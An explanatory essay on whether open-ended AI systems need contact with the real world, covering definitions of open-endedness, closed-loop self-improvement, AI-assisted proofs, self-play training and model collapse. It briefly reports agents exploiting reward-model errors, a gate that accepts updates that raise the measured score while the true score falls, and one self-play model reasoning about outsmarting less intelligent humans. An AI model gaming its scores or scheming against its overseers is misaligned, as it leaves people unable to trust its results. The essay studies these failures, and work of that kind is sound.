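# Whether open-ended AI needs contact with the real world and human culture

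## Open-endedness, closed systems and kinds of contact with the outside

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new things. Biological evolution and human technology are the usual examples. The idea entered computing largely through artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce life-like behaviour in software and machines. Researchers in that field wanted to know when simulated evolution keeps producing new forms, because most of their programs soon converged or began repeating earlier forms. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, trace the term's use for intelligent machines back to 1969. Machine-learning researchers have since taken up the idea because a system that keeps making discoveries could go well beyond what its makers knew.

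Whether an AI system can stay open-ended inside a sealed computer world, or needs continuing contact with physical reality, the internet or people, matters for safety as well as capability. Developers mostly train agents in simulation because, as Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) point out in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, real-world experience is slow and expensive to collect and can be dangerous. A sandbox is a computing environment that is also meant to stop a system from affecting anything outside it. If open-endedness needs outside contact, training in isolation cannot fully succeed, and developers have to choose between containing a system and keeping it from stalling. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that if such a system keeps surprising its observers, nobody can vouch in advance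 for what it will produce once released.

### Novel and learnable

Sheth and colleagues take their definition of open-endedness from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper by Google DeepMind researchers. Under this definition, a system counts as open-ended for a particular observer exactly when that observer finds its successive artifacts novel and also learnable. Artifacts can be nearly anything that comes in a sequence, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or strategies for a board game.

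The observer keeps a statistical model of the sequence, uses it to predict artifacts still to come, and scores each prediction with a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the loss on the artifact that appears at time $T$ when the observer has studied only the artifacts up to time $t$. Novelty is then the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

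Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$ and pick any later artifact: a still later one is harder to predict. The $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average over whatever randomness the system contains. Learnability fixes the artifact and lets the observer's study lengthen from $t$ to $t'$:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

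More history must always make the artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues concede that "always" is strict and suggest a weaker version in which the prediction loss is unlikely to rise.

They test the definition on two imaginary televisions. One shows static, with every pixel taking a random shade. The observer can learn something from it, namely that all shades are equally likely, and predictions improve until the observer has learned exactly that. Then only chance is left. With 256 shades of grey, the best possible forecaster pays 8 bits per pixel on tonight's static and 8 bits per pixel on static ten years from now. Every frame is unique, yet no later frame is harder than an earlier one, so novelty fails. (Read strictly, the inequality fails from the start, because an observer frozen at any stage of ignorance expects the same loss on all future static.)

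Every so often, someone uses a remote control to switch the other television to a random channel, whose pattern follows some arbitrary distribution. Each switch may well be surprising, but seeing forty channels does not help predict the forty-first, so a longer history does not lower the loss and the system is not learnable.

A research laboratory passes both tests, at least for a student elsewhere who reads its papers. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, and reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones.

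An earlier proposal by Sigaud and colleagues was looser, requiring only that, after any given time, something new to the observer eventually turns up. They acknowledged that a naive observer would judge a system open-ended if it set itself the goal of counting to ever larger numbers. Such a system fails the inequalities above, because anyone who has grasped the rule can predict every later goal.

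Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, think even the tighter version misses the point, since an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour for ever without getting better at anything. They measure useful information instead. Their setting is the bandit, a stripped-down learning problem in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward that depends on hidden facts about its environment. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward is the least information about those facts that an agent needs in order to choose actions earning that much on average:

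$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the hidden facts, $A$ for the chosen action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for the average reward that action brings, and $\mathbb{I}$ for the information that one carries about the other. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. A finite menu of actions never qualifies, because picking one action out of a thousand takes at most about ten bits, however much else there is to find out.

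An environment they call the insatiable bandit does qualify. It has an endless list of hidden random numbers, and the agent selects any finite set of them and receives their total, plus noise. About one number in six is positive and so worth including, and there is always another to find. The objection is fair as a point about capability, but the definition by Hughes and colleagues is more useful for the question of contact with people because it explicitly includes the observer.

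### The observer and the time horizon

The same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. It is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them. It is not open-ended to a mouse, which finds the designs novel but learns nothing from them, or to a superintelligent alien, which understands them but finds nothing new.

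AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, counts as open-ended only for people who play better than average but less than perfectly. An oracle that knew perfect play in Go and judged AlphaZero by its results against that play would never find it novel. An average player would find it novel at first but would stop learning from it once its style became too strange to imitate.

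The observer also decides what is interesting by choosing a loss that covers only the features it cares to predict. The observer must fix this loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, it could discard the system's artifacts, make up better ones and call the system open-ended. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the observers who matter most.

A system is infinitely open-ended if its output stays novel and learnable however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if it does so up to some horizon. Hughes and colleagues put the horizon of AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world, at about one month, after which novelty began to level off. The observer's memory can also set the limit. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will find them novel and learnable until their memory fills up.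 After that, they may forget what a derivative is and so learn nothing from an article on the chain rule.

No experiment can establish the infinite version because, as Sigaud and colleagues note, one would have to wait forever. All evidence from real systems therefore concerns finite horizons, while several of the theoretical arguments concern the infinite one. Even if a proof shows that a system must eventually stop being productive, the system could stay productive for centuries.

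### A few terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to reduce a loss. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes an environment, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. In self-play, the agent plays against itself. A foundation model is a large network that developers train on very broad data, usually from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. In procedural generation, a program builds environments from rules and random choices, as some video games do with their levels. These environments are one kind of generated world, which is any environment produced by a program or a trained model.

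Hughes and colleagues hold that a foundation model trained once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, for the same reason as the static television. An observer who can model the dataset eventually has nothing left to learn from the model's output, even if a human reader with an ordinary memory never reaches that point. They allow two ways around this limit. Developers retrain such models on fresh data, and a model can recombine ideas in response to new prompts if something external checks the results. Both add something from outside the frozen network, though not necessarily from outside the computer, since a verifier (a fixed check such as a proof checker or a code test) can run on the same machine.

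### Starting material, inflow and action

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines a closed system as one with "no inputs, no outputs". Schaul, who also co-wrote the definition of open-endedness, places the observer outside the system, so the observer's judgement cannot get back in. The learning therefore has to be steered by proxy feedback, a score inside the system that stands in for what the observer wants. The next section covers his argument that such a system can still improve far beyond its initial data.

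The "no outputs" condition has to be relaxed somewhat, because an observer must see something of the system to judge it. Schaul lets the observer watch the agent or examine a copy. Only inputs matter for the supply of novelty, so a closed system is one that receives nothing from outside once it has started running.

"Contact with the outside" still covers three different things. Starting material is the human data or knowledge that developers build in before they close the system. Inflow is new information that enters while the system runs. Action is anything the system does that changes the world outside it, including asking somebody a question.

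A system's starting material is easy to overlook when there is little of it. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) list everything AlphaZero began with: the rules, a network shaped to fit a board, the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on the length of a game. It saw no human games, yet it independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most while playing 44 million games of chess against itself. But the rules came from people. Hughes and colleagues suspect that human players can learn from such programs largely because humans invented the games.

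Like AlphaZero, AdA was trained without recorded human data. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes how the DeepMind team wrote a generator of simulated rooms, objects, goals and rules. Under one such rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come near each other, and other objects appear. The generator allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and the team drew a pool of 25 billion from it before training.

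Inflow lets a system observe the world, while action lets it intervene. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, use the example of students who spend the least time on their problem sets and get the highest grades. More records like these cannot show whether struggling students should work less, because talent may explain both the short hours and the high grades. Answering that question takes an expert's background knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of an experiment. A system that only reads can collect the results of other people's experiments, but it cannot run new ones.

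The assistant that Jiang and colleagues use as their running example falls on both sides of this distinction. It has inflow when it searches the web, and it acts when it hails a cab. The table compares a version of it that only reads with four other systems. The sealed language model is Schaul's hypothetical case, and the agents with accounts are the six that Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) released onto the open internet in *OpenLife*.

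| System | Starting material | Inflow while running | Action on the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Little: rules of the game, no human games | None | None |
| AdA, trained in generated 3D worlds | Little: a hand-written task generator | None | None |
| Sealed language model | Very large: human text | None | None |
| Language model that reads the live web | Very large: human text | Yes | Almost none: its page requests |
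| OpenLife agents with their own accounts | Very large: human text | Yes | Yes: posts, messages, earning money |

AlphaZero, AdA and the sealed language model are equally closed, but the language model contains a large part of written human culture. An argument that closed systems must eventually stop producing anything new may therefore hold for some of these systems and not others. No system in the table has inflow without a large stock of starting material. A robot that learned only from its own sensors, with no pretraining, would be such a system.

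### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that open-endedness requires outside contact can mean that, without contact, open-endedness is impossible, is impractical, or is possible but yields nothing people care about. Later sections test each of these claims. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) reports a proof that a system that retrains itself on its own output cannot find valid artifacts outside its initial range if retraining never widens the range of things it can generate. Much depends on whether that condition holds and on what counts as the range. A language model typically gives some probability, however tiny, to every string of words, so in the strict sense its range already includes every possible proof.

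*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that because every physical system is finite, no individual system can be an unbounded source of novelty, so if unbounded novelty exists, it may have to come from outside the individual. This limit matters only over an infinite horizon. A deterministic machine with 300 bits of memory must eventually repeat itself, but it has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. The argument also applies to a sealed population of finite agents, because the population is itself a finite system.

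Hughes and colleagues argue that collecting a fixed dataset in advance from which a model would learn to be open-ended is unlikely to be efficient, though they do not claim it is impossible. People seldom record how ideas develop, and a system must adapt to what an observer has already seen to remain novel and learnable to that observer. This objection applies to static datasets and does not extend to systems sealed off from the outside. The sources of endless tasks they propose include the internet, but also learned world models, which are neural networks that generate an interactive environment frame by frame and could run without any outside connection.

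On the remaining reading, a sealed system might go on forever, but probably no one would want the results. One example is the insatiable bandit, an inexhaustible world of random numbers. Hughes and colleagues worry about a more realistic case, in which a system free to explore all of mathematics ends up pursuing obscure theorems. Their definition of open-endedness depends on the observer, so such a system may be open-ended to some other judge but not to people.

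Human starting material could be enough of a remedy, since a model trained on human writing has also learned much of what humans find interesting. But Jiang and colleagues expect an assistant trained on a fixed collection of conversations to fall out of date as culture, events and language change. If people's interests drift in the same way, the starting material will serve a human observer only for a finite time.

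## The argument that a closed system can keep improving

Schaul's position paper argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability its makers want, as long as it receives informative and aligned feedback, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and resources. He presents these conditions as necessary for self-improvement, but the thesis also requires them to be sufficient together. His support for that comes mainly from reinforcement learning, where scaling up experience and computing power has let fairly simple methods solve problems that once looked out of reach. Few people would deny that an agent will learn under these conditions, so the argument depends on whether a closed system can keep supplying the feedback and experience itself.

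He defines self-improvement as a process in which an agent's performance rises and its own outputs affect what it learns from later. Chess self-play is a simple case, because the agent trains on games it has played. He focuses on a narrower case, in which the agent reads and writes language and its outputs become its inputs. He calls this Socratic learning, after Socrates, who refined knowledge through questioning rather than by collecting observations. He asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers talking undisturbed for thousands of years.

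### Feedback, coverage and capacity

Without feedback the agent would still change, but nothing would steer the changes toward improvement. In a closed system all feedback has to be proxy feedback, since even a remark from the observer that the latest essay was dull would count as an input. The makers therefore have to install the source of every score before they close the system, whether that is a reward function or a critic (a program that grades outputs).

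Reinforcement learning is good at correcting behaviour to raise a score, but it cannot correct the score, so a flaw in such a proxy persists. If a critic scores long answers slightly too highly, an agent that keeps raising its score will eventually write very long answers.

Schaul examines the kinds of feedback that developers used to train language models in 2024 and finds none sufficient for a closed system. Predicting the next word of human text gives a well-grounded score, but the score is only loosely related to usefulness and offers no guidance beyond the text. Human ratings track what people want, but they come from outside the system. Developers can also train a reward model, a network that imitates human raters, and include it in the closed system, but the agent can then exploit the reward model's errors. Those errors are worst on outputs unlike the ones the raters saw, which are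 the outputs an open-ended system is supposed to produce.

Good feedback does not ensure that the agent ever tries what would score well. A judge who always ranks the better of two proofs higher does not help if the agent never writes the better one. Coverage is the requirement that the agent keep exploring everything the observer cares about, even though it chooses its own experience and does not know what the observer will test. He finds it plausible that a model that starts from something as broad as the internet could produce new text without end, but he concedes that it is much harder to keep that text from drifting or narrowing as the model learns from it.

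He sets capacity aside because computing power keeps growing. His conclusion that only resources limit improvement therefore applies to a system that can keep adding memory and processors, and it is consistent with the point that a machine of fixed size must eventually repeat itself. The next section covers the separate objection that a closed loop also runs out of information.

### Language games and the critic that chooses them

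Schaul proposes meeting the feedback and coverage conditions with language games, a term he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Schaul's sense, a language game is a set of rules, expressible in code, under which one or more agents exchange language and each receives a score at the end. In a negotiation game, for example, two agents bargain over goods that they value differently, and when they agree, a few lines of code add up the value of what each one got. The bargaining generates new text every time and the code scores the outcome, so the agents get both experience and feedback without anyone outside taking part.

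He acknowledges that this follows almost by definition, because any interactive way of generating data with a workable score counts as a language game. His main proposal is to use many games. Playing a single game for millennia would probably produce narrow results, and nobody knows how to write one score that captures everything people want. Writing a reliable score for one small game is much easier. Something then has to decide which game the agent plays next, so the whole process becomes a game about games.

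That something is a "meta-critic", which judges whether a game does more good than harm overall instead of grading individual sentences. It can wait to judge until the agent has played the game for a while. Suppose that after a week of playing a persuasion game, an agent is better at winning arguments but worse at checking facts. The meta-critic can drop the game even if no one foresaw the problem. Noticing bad behaviour afterwards, he argues, may be much easier than designing a game that prevents it. If the makers include a sample of the tasks that the observer cares about, the system can also use its results on them to decide where to explore.

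Because games are code, a language agent could write new ones, at first by varying existing games and later from scratch. This would give the system an endless supply of games, but it is the weakest part of the argument. Schaul admits that inventing good games has no well-defined score. He leaves open whether a stand-in such as learning progress, meaning how fast the agent is improving, would preserve variety and alignment over time. He also expects people who build superhuman AI to keep checking and adjusting it during training, so his claim is about what a closed system could do in principle and does not recommend building one.

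### The Riemann example

His example is a sealed system whose observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a family that mathematicians already understood. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate very precisely how many primes there are below a given number.

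The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The closed system also contains a proof checker, a collection $C$ of theorems and conjectures, and a list $L$ of lemmas (intermediate results) that starts empty. The proof checker could be Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in $C$.

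A toy example shows how the loop makes progress. Let $C$ contain two statements, that the sum of two odd numbers is even and that the square of an odd number is odd, and let "odd" mean "not divisible by two". The agent tries to prove the first and fails. It then conjectures that every odd number has the form $2k+1$, proves this, and adds it to $L$. The agent can now prove the first target in one line, since $(2j+1)+(2k+1)=2(j+k+1)$, and the second in another, since $(2k+1)^2=2(2k^2+2k)+1$. It has earned two points and has a lemma it can reuse. Over time it learns to break hard theorems into parts and to write more widely useful lemmas, and it can prove a growing share of $C$. Eventually the verified mathematics includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

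The lemma itself earns nothing, so the agent cannot collect points by proving an endless series of sums such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. But if $C$ is finite, the points eventually run out. To be open-ended, the system would also have to add worthwhile conjectures to $C$, which brings back the problem of choosing games. Schaul notes that the example avoids most of the feedback problem, because in mathematics a program can check the answer.

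### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. This case is similar enough to Schaul's example that the differences between them are informative.

The checking was almost as closed as he imagined. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, a library of 17 million lines of Lean that depends directly only on Mathlib, the shared library of formalised mathematics. They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran his own checks on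 all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. People still had to write the statement of the hypothesis and check that it expresses what mathematicians mean.

Claude had learned from an enormous body of human writing, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, traces the proof's central estimate to theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, all established parts of number theory. New information also came in from outside. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI, a rival company, had announced, and ends on 16 November with the proof.

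Alpöge also guided the work. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says he brought it to a promising analogy with a simpler problem, after which Claude far outpaced him. Claude's contributions included the length of a chain of theta lifts on which the argument depends. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done it alone, but the episode shows only that it did not. In an earlier attempt that Anthropic describes, Claude received little more than an instruction to take a real stab at the hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but drew on decades of earlier work to raise the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

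OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, looks more like a loop that reuses its own results. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, reports that by OpenAI's account about 10,000 agents working at once reached a proposed solution in 88 hours, with another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. An intermediate result about the related Euler equations went back into the search, much as a lemma enters $L$. But outsiders dispute what went into the run. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on a rival proof, has questioned whether their private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool informed the company's work.

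These runs are good evidence that a pretrained model and a proof checker can achieve a great deal together. They are much weaker evidence about a system that gets no human steering or outside input. The runs produced a valid proof, but not yet one that an observer can learn from, and learnability matters as much as novelty in the definition by Hughes and colleagues. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved and takes some of its inputs from the Lean development. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. A sealed system could measure proof length and reward shorter proofs, though a short proof can still be hard to understand.

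### Self-play without human-written tasks

Experiments with smaller models have removed the human steering. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took language models with 7 billion adjustable numbers, pretrained on human text, and trained them further without human-written tasks or answers. The same model sets the tasks and solves them. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to supply a missing piece: the output, an input that would produce the output, or the program itself, given examples of what it does. The computer checks the solver's answer by running the code.

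The solver earns a point for a correct answer. If a fraction $s$ of its attempts at a task succeed, the proposer earns $1-s$, or nothing when $s=0$. A task that the solver gets right seven times in eight earns the proposer 0.125, and one that it gets right once in eight earns 0.875. The proposer therefore gains most from tasks that the solver can solve but rarely does, and these tasks get harder as the solver improves. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

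The average score on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a general model and by 15.2 for one specialised in code, although the training contained only programming puzzles. Models that other researchers had trained on human-chosen coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. This is real improvement from a loop that took in no outside data. However, the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so some of the gain may come from making existing knowledge easier to use. The interpreter also scores only answers, so nothing in the reward discouraged one model in the study from producing a passage of reasoning about outsmarting less intelligent humans.

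In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model writes mathematics questions, another answers each of them many times, and the most common answer counts as correct, without an interpreter to check it. Over three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score across mathematics tests rose from about 49 to about 55. The model was still improving in the third round, but as the questions got harder, the share of the most common answers that were actually correct had fallen from 79% to 63%.

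### When the measured score and the true score part

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a model in which an agent proposes a replacement for itself, and an automatic judge, such as a test suite or reward model, accepts or rejects it. They prove that no judge that always reaches a decision can both accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

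The proof constructs a candidate program that the gate misjudges. Suppose a program scores 1 if it prints 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current agent prints 0. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current agent or rejects an improvement. Adding randomness to the gate does not remove the problem. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder to construct, but one still exists.

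The theorem describes a worst case. A gate can avoid every false acceptance by requiring a machine-checked proof that the new version is better. Such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements but may still find infinitely many others, so the theorem does not show that a closed system must stop improving. It also does not show that people would judge better. Moser and colleagues say only that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human.

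Their second result matters more for closed systems because it doesn't depend on trickery. They restrict the gate to a fixed set of tasks with a time limit, where it can compare measured scores perfectly. They then construct a series of updates that all pass the gate while the agent gets worse. With six tasks, the series runs as follows.

| Version | Right within the time limit (measured score) | Right but late | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
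|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong, but the gate detects only the gain. With $2k$ tasks, $k$ such updates raise the measured score from zero to $k$ and halve the true score.

The decline has a floor in this example because every answer that is right within the limit also counts toward the true score, so the true score can't fall below the measured one. A proof checker provides a similar floor, since it may fail to confirm a true statement but does not confirm a false one. Reward models and majority votes don't, because they can give credit for wrong answers. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting periodically with a longer limit, which a sealed system can do for itself. It remains an open question how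 fast an agent could drift if it adapted to the test schedule.

Some things that an open-ended system produces have no checker. Mathematics advances through new definitions as well as new proofs, and Lean can confirm that a definition makes sense but not that it is useful. A definition's value may take a long time to become clear. Algebraists began using square roots of negative numbers to solve cubic equations in the sixteenth century, and three hundred years later Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of such numbers. This matters because the proof in *Beyond Fixed Representations* applies only to systems whose range never widens, and useful new concepts are one way to widen it.

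The Riemann proof does not settle whether AI can supply new ideas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas, which suggests a connection, but Williams judges the proof still too long and rough for anyone to tell how much of it is new.

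Schaul responds to worries about imperfect judges by arguing that many narrow games demand less precision than one universal score. This holds only if the games have different flaws. If one game rewards long answers and another rewards short ones, an agent that plays both has little incentive to favour either, and the meta-critic can drop whichever game does more harm. But games that rely on the same reward model will all favour whatever that model overrates, so playing more of them strengthens the agent's bias.

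The meta-critic can have the same blind spot. If it judged the updates in the table with the gate's time limit, it would approve all three, while a meta-critic with a longer limit would object to the first. So the leniency he describes depends on the system containing at least one test that is better than the scores it trains on. The system's makers can install such a test for proofs and programs before they close the system, but for essays, jokes or political ideas, the best they can install is a record of what people had liked up to that day.

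## Whether a closed loop runs out of information

A record of what people liked up to a certain day soon goes out of date, and a sealed system cannot find out what has changed. A theorem in information theory seems to generalise this point, because it holds that processing cannot add information about something outside the system. In 2026 several research groups applied the theorem to language models that train on their own output. The theorem does limit sealed systems, but it barely affects mathematics and games, and it explains little of the damage that researchers have measured in models trained this way.

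### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so it takes 20 bits to single out one of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, equally likely options. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits that someone lacks about an unknown $X$, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average number they still lack after seeing $Y$. Mutual information is the difference:

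$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Let $X$ be a coin toss and $Y$ a witness's report of it. The mutual information is one bit if the witness always tells the truth and zero if the witness answers at random.

Now suppose a journalist who did not see the toss writes an article $Z$ using only the witness's report. The data processing inequality states that $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$. The proof splits the information that the report and the article together carry about the toss in two ways:

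$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

The article adds no information about the toss for someone who already has the report, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Y)$. The journalist may still guess the toss correctly when the witness was wrong, but mutual information is an average over all possible cases, and lucky guesses do not raise it.

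Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to a model that learns from itself. Let $X$ be whatever the model is supposed to learn and $P_t$ the model's adjustable numbers at round $t$. The model generates training data $Q_t$, and training on that data turns $P_t$ into $P_{t+1}$. If neither step uses any signal about $X$ beyond what $P_t$ contains, then

$$I(X;P_{t+1})\le I(X;P_t,Q_t)=I(X;P_t).$$

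The equality holds because the generated data depend only on the model and on random draws independent of $X$. Applying the result to each round shows that the thousandth model has no more information about $X$ than the original, whatever the training method. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) derive the same limit for a loop in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output. They add that finite samples and imperfect training will usually reduce the information.

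The argument depends on the assumption that no other signal about $X$ enters the loop. Fresh data break it, and so can feedback from an environment or an independent verifier. Li and colleagues call such a signal $S$ and show that the limit becomes

$$I(X;P_{t+1})\le I(X;P_t)+I(X;S\mid P_t).$$

The added term is the information about $X$ that the signal carries and the model does not already contain. Random sampling does not contribute to this term, because it only gives the loop varied candidates, and something that carries information about the task has to select among them.

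The signal must also not drift along with the model. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether a response complied. They then repeatedly trained the judge on its own verdicts. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected nearly all of them.

Li and colleagues count a loop as open if it has a fixed verifier, even if the verifier is a program on the same machine. A system that is closed in Schaul's sense can contain such a verifier, as AlphaZero does with its built-in rules. The limit on self-training therefore does not contradict Schaul, who requires the feedback inside a closed system to be informative. The inequality still applies to the machine as a whole, which never holds more information about the outside than its makers put in, but the model within it can draw on whatever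 the verifier contains.

### A fact of 20 bits

Suppose a parcel is in one of 1,048,576 lockers, arranged in 256 aisles of 4,096. The model learned the aisle from its training text, so it has 8 of the 20 bits needed to locate the parcel. If it then receives no outside information, it can write a million pages about parcels and train on them, but it will never have more than 8 bits about where this one is. It may end up with fewer if the training damages what it had learned.

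Now let the system open lockers, which is an action that brings inflow. Going one by one through the 4,096 lockers in the aisle takes about 2,048 tries on average. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a formula for the information gained from checking $b$ of $n$ places:

$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b).$$

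With $n=4{,}096$ lockers, opening 12 yields about 0.04 bits on average, and opening 2,048 yields 6.5. But if a clerk will say whether the parcel is in a given half of the remaining lockers, each answer yields one bit, and 12 questions are enough to find it. The missing information is 12 bits either way, but well-chosen tests get it about 170 times faster.

The makers could instead install a program that confirms or rejects each locker number the model enters. The machine as a whole then contains all 20 bits from the start, and the model can find the missing 12 by guessing, without outside input.

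Writing down the last six digits of $7^{1{,}000{,}000}$ takes just under 20 bits, because there are a million possible endings. But the digits follow from the rules of arithmetic, so anyone who has the rules only has to calculate them. Repeated squaring takes 25 multiplications, keeping only the last six digits each time, and gives 000001. A machine sealed off from the world can do this as easily as a connected one.

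### Training on one's own output

Model collapse is the decline of generative models as each generation trains on more of the previous one's output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Zenil and colleagues show that even perfect training would bring no improvement if a model's only objective is to reproduce its predecessor's output, because the best it could do is copy that output exactly.

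Real successors train on a finite sample, which causes a further loss. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, where each generation draws $N$ samples and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. On average, each generation loses $1/N$ of its diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ. With 100 samples per generation, diversity halves in about 69 generations, and with a million it takes nearly 700,000. If the sample size grows each generation as $10^2, 11^2, 12^2, \ldots$, on average nine-tenths of the original diversity is never lost. In this simple model, collapse depends on sample size as well as on isolation.

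Real data can also counteract the drift. Suppose each generation mixes in a share of data from a fixed reference distribution. Zenil and colleagues correct an earlier claim that this share must never fall below some minimum. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, yet after 99 generations only 1% of the original error remains. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. These calculations leave out sampling noise, which also has to shrink.

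This calculation doesn't require new reference data. A sealed system could keep its original human text and mix some of it into every generation, so the starting text may be enough to prevent collapse. But this would only hold the model to what that text already contained. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that the error levels off when developers add synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data. It also suggests that long-term robustness may require fresh real data in every round.

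Researchers disagree about how much synthetic data it takes to harm a model. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as its training data grow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds, in a simplified statistical model, that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Both results can be true, because a model can stop improving without collapsing.

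Loops in which a model earns rewards for its answers fail differently, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) distinguishes their collapse from the kind that builds up across generations. Wang and colleagues ran six such loops for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on competition mathematics. The six included Absolute Zero and R-Zero, self-play methods that had improved other models. Accuracy under Absolute Zero peaked at 48.3% in round 9 and fell to 41.6% by round 15, while accuracy under R-Zero fell from 48.7% to 44.3%. A loop with no safeguards peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. Between those rounds, the average number of different correct solutions it found in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

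The inequality does not explain this fall, because an upper limit on information would by itself produce a plateau. The bare loop also received information about the right answers in every round, since Wang and colleagues checked its answers against the true ones, yet it still declined. They attribute the decline to the model training more and more heavily on solutions it already produced often, which crowds out correct solutions it rarely produced.

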